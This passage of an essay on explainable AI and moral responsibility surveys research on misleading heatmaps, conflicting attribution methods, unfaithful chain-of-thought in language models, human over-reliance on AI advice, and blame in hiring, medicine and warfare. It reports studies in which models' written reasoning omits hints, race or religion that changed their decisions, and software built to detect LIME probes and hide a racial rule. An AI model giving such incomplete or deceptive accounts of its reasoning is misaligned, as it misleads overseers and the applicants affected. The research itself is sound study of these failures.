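For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a label such as "tumour", and colours the pixels that affect the score most.

In Rudin's best-known example, one heatmap showed the evidence that a photograph contained a Siberian husky, and another showed the evidence that it contained a transverse flute. The two maps were almost identical, so neither could show why the network preferred one label to the other. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. A single picture shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Rudin and colleagues later built networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, such as the beak of a known bird. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues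 showed that these networks could match parts that look nothing alike to a person, so even built-in explanations need testing.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps more systematically in 2018. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change as this happens. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the upper layers were random, while simple gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels, and some maps still looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps that failed were mostly picking out edges, which a doctor could easily mistake for attention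 to the outline of a tumour.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that these results depended partly on the choice of task, and Alexander Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that the randomisation test can favour noisy maps. Passing the test does not show that a map is faithful, although failing it is still a bad sign.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. A program searches for a small change to the application that would reverse the output, such as $1,000 less debt in one of Rudin's examples, and anyone with access to the software can rerun the application with that change. But many changes may reverse the same output, and whoever designs the tool chooses which to report. If April would have made the shortlist with either another year's experience or a different postcode, telling Herbert only about the experience would be true but would hide the discrimination.

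### When methods disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often got conflicting explanations of the same output from different methods. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most, and even on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. Data scientists had no agreed way to choose between methods, and many relied on rules of thumb or on whichever method they knew best.

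Tessa Han and colleagues explained much of the disagreement later that year. They showed that eight common methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, all approximate the software with a simpler model, but differ in which altered cases they consider and how they measure error. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. This doesn't help April if the company's tool attributes the decision to her work history and her lawyer's tool attributes it to her postcode.

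Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, as the 20 and 0 do in the example, and when two models are added together, their explanations add up too. For any reasonably flexible kind of model, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in some feature would raise the score, because it can give an applicant the same shares under models that behave very differently near her.

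The theorem means that nobody can assume an explanation is informative just because the method has attractive mathematical properties. It does not show that these methods usually fail on real software. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the software repeatedly to find out. Much of the best recent evidence about language models comes from experiments of this kind.

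### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Companies increasingly use language models to screen applicants. Such a model can write out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", before giving an answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the model computes each word using a huge number of internal values, and the text may leave out factors in that computation that affected the answer.

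*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a faithful account. The written steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must really depend on them, and the account must include every critical cause. In one example from the paper, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined addition with something like a memorised table of sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also sampled 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 relied on the written reasoning to show how a model worked or that it was safe, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

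Researchers measure how often models leave out a cause of their answers by planting one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a separate AI model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning was judged to have done so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer before.

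These rates are higher than in a 2025 study by Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's test, apparently in part because the hints were more explicit. Judging the same cases by a different method also raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The exact figures therefore mean little, but every study finds that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

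A manager may also see only the final answer and not the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases where a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In another 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the hinted answer 819 times, and its final answers never mentioned the hint.

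Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar omissions in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés and changed only the signs of race or gender. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, despite instructions not to discriminate. Changing the signs of race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention either as a factor in any of them.

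Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants who belonged to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. When religion reversed a decision, the model cited it only 12.4 per cent of the time. Across seven models and three kinds of decision, however, the models openly cited many of the factors that the researchers suspected of influencing decisions.

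Written reasoning is probably most reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, but also evidence that models may keep writing long after they have reached an answer. A hard math problem may require written steps, but deciding whether to interview someone usually doesn't, and almost any résumé contains something that could justify either decision. Written reasoning may therefore be least reliable for the sort of decision April and Steve care about.

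### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint does not make an account unfaithful. A short text cannot include everything that happened inside a model, so it may be accurate but incomplete. For one model, generating 16 accounts per question instead of one raised the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's opinion to nearly 90 per cent. Generating more accounts made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting. They also took accounts that omitted the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many of the tests this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the written steps had influenced some of the answers.

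This is a good objection to calling all such accounts rationalisations, but it does not help Herbert much. If race lowered April's ranking, he will not learn of the discrimination from an account that mentions only her experience, whether that account is false or merely incomplete. An explanation meant to make someone responsible for a decision has to include whatever would make the decision wrong. Asking for 16 accounts might sometimes reveal it, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers as well as different explanations each time it runs, so an account from the twelfth attempt may not explain the decision the company acted on.

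*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that these accounts are useful on the whole. Other AI models predicted how a model would judge a slightly different case, such as a patient of another age, and they did better when they could read the model's explanation of its first answer. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' errors. If a predictor was right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation, removing a third of its errors would raise this to 80 per cent.

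However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A manager who reads hundreds of explanations a week might learn a lot about the software in general and still be badly wrong about April.

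### Looking for causes inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks ran test cases that differed only in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages showed how the model represented race or gender. They then shifted the model's activations to the midpoint between the two groups while it read real résumés. This cut the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and it worked even when the only sign of race was a historically Black college. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

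Changing the models' representation of race changed their decisions, which is strong evidence that this representation helped cause the difference. A company could run April's application with and without the adjustment to see whether her race mattered. But it would first have to suspect race, and a cause that nobody suspects is much harder to discover.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three current tools can help identify what caused a model's behaviour. The tools turn a model's internal values into descriptions that people can read. The researchers collected strange behaviours from real conversations and found by experiment which changes to the prompt removed them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and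 "b". They then asked another AI model to predict which changes would matter. It did no better with any of the tools than when it only read the conversation.

The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. One of them explicitly stated the connection in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where one existed. Similar tools had done well in earlier tests, but on models that researchers had trained to hide some quirk, and such training tends to leave obvious traces. Karvonen and colleagues only let the tools read the internal values, so methods that trace or alter the connections inside a model might do better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) follows how ideas develop inside a model as it writes each word, and uses this to detect where its written reasoning becomes unfaithful.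 Such a warning could help Herbert even if nobody could tell him the real cause.

For ordinary decisions, changing the input and seeing how the decision changes is still more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that investigating one behaviour this way takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars. A company could afford that for each rejected finalist, though perhaps not for each of 100,000 applicants.

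### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid these problems by using models simple enough to read. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of the following conditions was about as accurate:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- more than three previous offences

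Anyone can see that this model treats young men differently from young women, and can argue about whether it should. A defendant can also check whether the court has his age and record right, which is much harder to do with 130 factors. If clerks get one entry in 100 wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin says that for data in the form of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. More recent evidence mostly supports this. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of readable model with seven widely used machine-learning models on 20 datasets, and reported in 2025 that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models add up a separate contribution from each feature, which people can inspect on a graph. But Noah Hollmann and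 colleagues showed in the same year that a large neural network pretrained on artificial tables beat the previous best methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Readable models may therefore be less accurate on smaller datasets, and a bank or court should compare readable and opaque models on its own data before accepting an opaque one.

Readable rules usually lose much more accuracy on free text and images. No short list of rules can assess a covering letter as well as a language model can. A company could still use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience, show each one to the applicant for correction, and then rank people with a readable formula. The language model might make mistakes, but people could check the extracted facts against the résumé. This would not work for a vague quality like "leadership potential", because nobody could tell whether the score was correct.

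### Who is to blame for a misleading explanation?

Suppose April's race lowered her ranking, but the explanation gave her short management experience as the reason. Herbert checks her résumé, finds that she has managed people for two years and the other candidates for six, and rejects her. He is less to blame for the discrimination than if he had received an accurate explanation and ignored it. Similarly, a nurse is less to blame for injecting a patient from a mislabelled vial if she checked the label, as she should have.

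His excuse may even be better than if he had received no explanation. Without one, he would know that he didn't know why April ranked low, and he could be to blame for not investigating. The false explanation gives him a reason not to investigate. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, similarly worries that soldiers may be less alert to an AI system's mistakes because the system is explainable.

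The strength of Herbert's excuse depends on how much he should have trusted the explanation. Suppose race affects one ranking in ten, and the software's explanations mention it in 25 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. If an explanation does not mention race, the chance that race affected the ranking falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent (0.075/0.975). If the explanations mentioned race in 90 per cent of those cases, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. If they never mentioned it, as in the hiring experiment, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. Herbert can hardly be expected to work this out without the figures, but the company that bought the software could have asked for them.

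He has no excuse if the explanation is obviously wrong, for example if it states that April speaks no foreign language but her résumé lists two. If the stated reason is a bad one, such as that she "would not fit in", he is to blame for acting on it, even if it did not affect the ranking. He also still has to answer to April. If he told her the software had marked her down for lack of experience and later learns that this was false, he should tell her.

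Whoever supplied the false explanation may be more to blame than if they had supplied none. The clearest case is deliberate deception. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this was possible by building software that based its decisions about real defendants on race but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked like one of the artificial copies that LIME creates, so LIME reported the harmless rule. A vendor who sold such software to Herbert's company would be using him much as a poisoner uses a nurse who thinks the syringe contains medicine. Criminal law treats the poisoner as the killer, and morally the vendor would be the one who discriminated against April, even though Herbert made the final decision.

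Careless suppliers are probably more common. Researchers have been publishing evidence of misleading explanations since at least 2018, so a vendor that sells explanations in 2026 without testing them is at fault. The vendor could test them by changing applicants' race, postcode or college and checking whether the explanations mention the change when it alters the ranking. A company that keeps the model's full reasoning but shows managers only the final answer has even less excuse. If the reasoning mentions April's race and the answer does not, the company could have discovered the omission, which Herbert did not know about.

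Suppliers can also use explanations to shift blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* warns that software may look like a responsible agent when it gives reasons, which draws attention away from the people who designed it. It adds that counterfactual explanations can make the people affected seem to be in control. If a bank tells Steve he would have got the loan with £1,000 less debt, the refusal may seem his own fault, even if the bank's software set the limit for no good reason.

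A supplier may also have tested its explanations carefully, told buyers that about 6 per cent of them are badly misleading, and advised managers to check the reasons against the file. If Herbert follows that advice and one of the 6 per cent still misleads him, perhaps nobody is to blame for the discrimination. When a language model gives a false account of its reasoning, no person has lied. In that case the explanation has not closed the responsibility gap, and may have widened it, because Herbert might have investigated further without an explanation.

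## How explanations affect those who decide and those who assign blame

Herbert could receive an accurate explanation of April's ranking and still overlook the discrimination, because he was in a hurry, trusted the software or did not see what a particular college or postcode implied. Experiments can show how much people use the explanations they are given. In other experiments, researchers ask bystanders and mock jurors whom they blame when an AI system was involved in a mistake.

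Some of these experiments measure felt responsibility, which is how responsible people think they are for what they did. Others measure attributed responsibility, which is how responsible other people judge them to be. Both can differ from actual responsibility, which depends on what a person controlled and was in a position to know. A driver may blame himself for years for an accident he could not have avoided, and a jury may blame the wrong person. Experiments still bear indirectly on actual responsibility, because they can show what people notice when given certain evidence. If hardly anyone would notice something with the evidence Herbert had, it would be unfair to say he was in a position to know it.

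### Telling good advice from bad

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. An explanation puts Herbert in a better position to decide only if it helps him tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

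*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the verdict of an AI model, GPT-5.1, and half also saw its reasons. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the model agreed with three car experts 75 per cent of the time.

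| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small fall in the second row could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasons helped people spot mistakes. The share of correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points with the reasons, because people agreed with the model more often and it was usually right. If the model had been right only a quarter of the time and the reasons had changed people's behaviour by the same amounts, decisions would have been slightly worse with them (0.25 × 4.7 − 0.75 × 2.3 ≈ −0.6 points).

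Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. When the two agreed, people were more willing to follow the overall advice, although the researchers had made that advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people decided much as they would have without seeing them.

Under-reliance was the more common mistake. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Every group would have done better by always following the model. But a manager who always follows the software contributes nothing to the decision and will pass on every discriminatory recommendation it makes.

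Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older model, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the model was wrong. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so lack of feedback cannot be the reason. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them more accurate.

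The results of the two experiments differ less than they seem to, because the improvement among the car buyers was small and only just statistically significant. In both experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept advice. These results also fit an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI advice improved people's decisions on average but that adding explanations didn't improve them further.

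There are exceptions. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. Mishra and colleagues cite one in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in particular. They also cite evidence that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation.

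That last idea is plausible, but checking the stated facts is not always enough. The reasons based on photographs mentioned only the car's visible condition, so people could look for the scratches themselves, but they still had to judge whether the scratches made the price too high. Herbert would be in the same position if the software correctly reported that April had changed jobs twice but gave this far too much weight.

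### When trained people get biased advice

A clinical experiment comes closer to Herbert's situation, because the researchers deliberately biased the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In some cases they saw the output of an ordinary model, and in others that of a biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

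Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore restored only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and this could have been chance. A useful benefit is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the heatmaps ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

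This affects what clinicians are "in a position to know". To detect the bias, they had to notice that a heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray and realise that this cast doubt on the diagnosis. If most competent clinicians miss such a clue, it seems harsh to blame one of them for it. Hospital managers who have read the study and still rely on heatmaps to expose bias have less excuse. The result may not apply to written explanations, because one that gave the patient's age as the reason for diagnosing pneumonia would be much easier to question.

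Experts may not gain much from heatmaps even when nobody has biased the system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with a prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons completed the three conditions in sequence, practice may account for some of the improvement.

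*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who had no AI, whether the system gave only a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. With only a label, wrong suggestions misled tutors 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. When the system wrote out its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Expertise seems to offer some protection, but not enough to make tutors a reliable safeguard.

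Even so, none of these results shows that explanations are useless for keeping people responsible. A manager who ignores a clear explanation still has no excuse, even if many others do the same. The experiments give more reason to doubt that being responsible leads people to make fewer wrongful decisions, which was one of the main reasons for wanting someone to blame.

### Simulated decisions to kill

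Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

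| | University participants (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. They changed their answers about 65 per cent of the time even when it communicated only through a text box during the task, so making it less humanlike had little effect. They were less willing to change an answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

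The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues shows how readily people defer to a machine when they are unsure of themselves and have no evidence of its reliability. It did not test explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have helped. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was a memory test that did not resemble military targeting.

University participants who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, and were no more confident after changing it, so they knew they might be wrong. If a real operator in that state of mind fired at people she had at first taken for civilians, the robot's disagreement would be a poor excuse, because she could have held her fire. She would have a better excuse if tests had shown that the robot was much more accurate than she was.

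Future officers also change their minds on advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and later recommended minimising civilian deaths.

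After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But the similarity between the two groups counts against the idea that soldiers defer more readily to machines than to people.

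The cadets could also give reasons for their choices, citing outcomes, the duty to protect people, their own values and trust in their teammate. Being able to defend a decision seems to make a cadet answerable for it, but it is not good evidence that she reached it independently of the adviser, because some cadets were defending a different decision a few questions later.

### Feeling less responsible

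Only one of the recent military experiments measured felt responsibility directly. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports that participants said they were less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems. An earlier version of the paper describes the participants as cadets playing drone operators, who decided whether to attack based on whether enemies were present and the risk to others nearby.

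By contrast, the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who makes something happen, rose in the morally difficult situations when it was measured implicitly. Psychologists usually do this by asking people how much time seemed to pass between an action and its effect, because people tend to judge the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. A cadet might therefore feel strongly that she launched the attack and still think the AI shared responsibility for it.

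She may be wrong about that. If she understood the risk to civilians and was free to refuse, she is responsible for attacking, however she feels about it. The main worry when people feel less responsible is that they may take less care or behave worse.

The civilian experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* gives some support to this worry. People deciding how much money to give someone else could involve an AI system in the decision, and those who did gave significantly less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. This does not prove that they involved it to escape responsibility, since they may have wanted to think it was responsible after they had already involved it. In either case, the AI seems to have made people more comfortable acting selfishly.

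Neither experiment was designed to test explanations, and their effect is not obvious. If the software gave Herbert reasons that he could weigh, he might be more likely to see the decision as his own. Or he might feel less responsible, because he could give April a respectable justification that he had not thought of himself. An experiment could test this by asking managers how responsible they felt after making the same decision with and without an explanation.

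### Who gets the blame when software gives reasons

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, predicts that explanations may draw blame towards the software. The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that we blame someone when we see that they acted for reasons that damage our relationship with them, and change our attitude to that relationship. Software that states its reasons seems to give people something to respond to in this way. It may also appear to have acted intentionally, because people usually explain intentional actions by citing reasons, and it may appear more capable than it is, because people trust explanations too much. Both impressions could increase blame, since psychologists have found that people blame someone more when they think that person acted intentionally or could have prevented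 the harm.

Lima and colleagues think that companies might deliberately encourage people to blame the software instead of the company, which other writers call "agency laundering". They recommend using readable models where possible, testing explanations on the people who will receive them, and regulating developers by law instead of relying on voluntary measures. But their paper reports no new experiment, and it was an open question whether people would react as they predicted.

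The same researchers tested the question a year later. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 209 Americans about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Some participants learned nothing about the reason, some learned that Taylor lacked experience, and others learned that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

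The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much blame anyone received. When the explanation was that Taylor was a woman, participants blamed the developer and the company more, but not the software. Two further experiments, with 406 and 538 people, changed the setting to a hospital whose software gave Taylor low priority in the emergency room. The results were similar. Together, the three experiments showed that the content of an explanation affected blame, but they showed no effect of simply giving one.

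These results count against the prediction that explanations shift blame to software. People who blamed the software also blamed its developer slightly more than others did, so blaming the software does not seem to protect the developer. The results also count against the hope that any explanation will help the public identify the responsible humans. In an early study that Lima and colleagues cite, by contrast, people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

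The findings give a vendor a reason to be dishonest. If its software rejected April because of her race, falsely attributing the rejection to her experience would probably attract no more blame than giving no explanation, and much less than telling the truth.

Lima and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about Herbert himself, because the software made the decision alone and the "user" was a company or a hospital. Participants were not asked to judge a manager who had seen the explanation and approved the rejection anyway, the case on which the operator claim depends. The explanations were also single sentences that participants had no reason to doubt, while a real explanation might be long, vague or unfaithful.

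In the hospital stories, participants blamed the hospital more when Taylor died than when a doctor eventually saw her and gave her medicine, although the hospital had used the same software in the same way in both cases. Many philosophers think that luck of this kind cannot make someone more blameworthy. If they are right, the responsibility participants attributed to the hospital depended partly on something other than its actual responsibility.

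General information about how systems work may affect people's views even less than an explanation of one decision. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment with 716 people, in which telling participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views. They may have known this already or not thought it relevant to whether the decision was fair.

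### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Jurors are more useful for thinking about someone like Herbert because they have to decide whether a particular person is at fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI system had caught the problem or had also missed it.

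AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9 per cent of participants found against the radiologist when the system had caught a problem the radiologist missed. Participants were more lenient when the system had missed it too. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that participants were also more lenient if they knew how often the system made mistakes.

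A juror can reasonably take the system's verdict into account. If a good system also missed the bleeding, the bleeding was probably hard to see. The system's error rates matter too. Suppose 5 per cent of scans show bleeding, and a system flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Only about 32 per cent of the scans it flags will show bleeding (0.045/0.14). A juror who hears only that the system flagged the scan may think the radiologist ignored near-certain evidence, especially since the juror already knows the system was right.

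In a follow-up, the team varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) says that the radiologist missed bleeding the AI had flagged, and that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once and 52.9 per cent when the radiologist read it twice, compared with 56.3 per cent when there was no AI.

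The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but someone who reads a scan twice has taken more care, so the jurors may have been responding to a real difference in fault. The same result could also tempt hospitals to add a second reading as a formality, since even a three-second reading would look careful in court.

None of these versions tested whether explaining the AI's finding would change the jurors' verdict. An explanation might make the radiologist look worse if it showed that the AI had pointed to the exact spot where the patient was bleeding. It might help her if it gave a reason that a competent doctor would have rejected. The mock jurors also read a short account at home, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with one another, so a real jury might judge either case differently.

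Doctors may nevertheless conclude from the results that it is safer to agree with the system. Jurors are likely to be relatively lenient with a radiologist who defers to it when both are wrong, and severe with one who overrules it when it was right. Even if he could easily have ordered a biopsy, the radiologist who suspected cancer but deferred to a more accurate system would probably do better in court than a colleague who trusted her own judgement and was wrong. Fear of blame would then encourage the over-reliance that human review is supposed to prevent.

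## What a commander must understand before an attack

A commander who doubts an AI system's choice of target may have only minutes to decide, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis can often order another test. The enemy may also be trying to deceive the commander's system. The law of war still requires her to find out certain things before she attacks. Most of the relevant rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and many of them also bind states that have not joined it.

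### What the law requires her to know

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, examine three duties that apply to every attack. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality allows an attack that will kill civilians, but not if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are all the feasible steps an attacker can take to check the target and keep harm to civilians to a minimum. If the attack relies on AI, each duty requires the commander to know something about the system:

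| Duty | What she needs to know about the system |
|---|---|
| Distinction | What it can tell apart in this place, and how often it mistakes civilians for targets |
| Proportionality | How much damage it is likely to do, and to whom |
| Precautions | Which conditions or enemy tricks make it fail, and whether another weapon or a further check would be safer |

The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", so the law judges a commander on what she should have taken into account, including the available intelligence and the weapon's characteristics. It does not penalise her for bad luck or a reasonable mistake. This standard is close to the epistemic condition for moral responsibility.

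The duties mainly require predictability, and nothing in the table is an explanation of a particular output. A commander who knows that a sensor confuses buses with troop carriers in fog can keep it away from a foggy road without knowing why it confuses them.

Some weapons are unlawful however carefully a commander uses them, because nobody can direct them at a specific target. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its crews could not aim it at particular targets in Zagreb. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review each new weapon before adopting it, to check whether its use would be lawful.

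### When opacity makes an attack unlawful

Kwik and Van Engers argue that a fully opaque AI weapon could fail these requirements and so violate the law of war, even though no rule mentions such AI. Armies want AI most for tasks that programmers cannot reduce to rules, such as picking out fighters in a crowded city. Machine learning can handle some of these tasks, but the resulting systems are often opaque. If engineers cannot see what a system has learned, they will struggle to guarantee that it will work as well in a real city as it did on its training data. No test can cover every situation, so the commander cannot foresee how the system will react to untested conditions. After a mistake, the law also requires finding the cause and preventing a repeat, which investigators may be unable to do.

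This argument supports explanations less than it seems to. The attack would be unlawful because the commander could not foresee the weapon's effects, and opacity is only one possible reason for that. Kwik and Van Engers accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate. They also think a commander cannot realistically be expected to study the algorithm in the field and needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation she faces. She can get much of that understanding from instructions and warnings based on earlier tests. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses that the operators could have guarded against if they had known about them.

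The demand for readable models applies mainly to developers, who can still correct the faults they find. An opaque weapon might be lawful if it has a narrow task and has been well tested, but even a simple weapon might be unlawful if its sensor has been badly tested.

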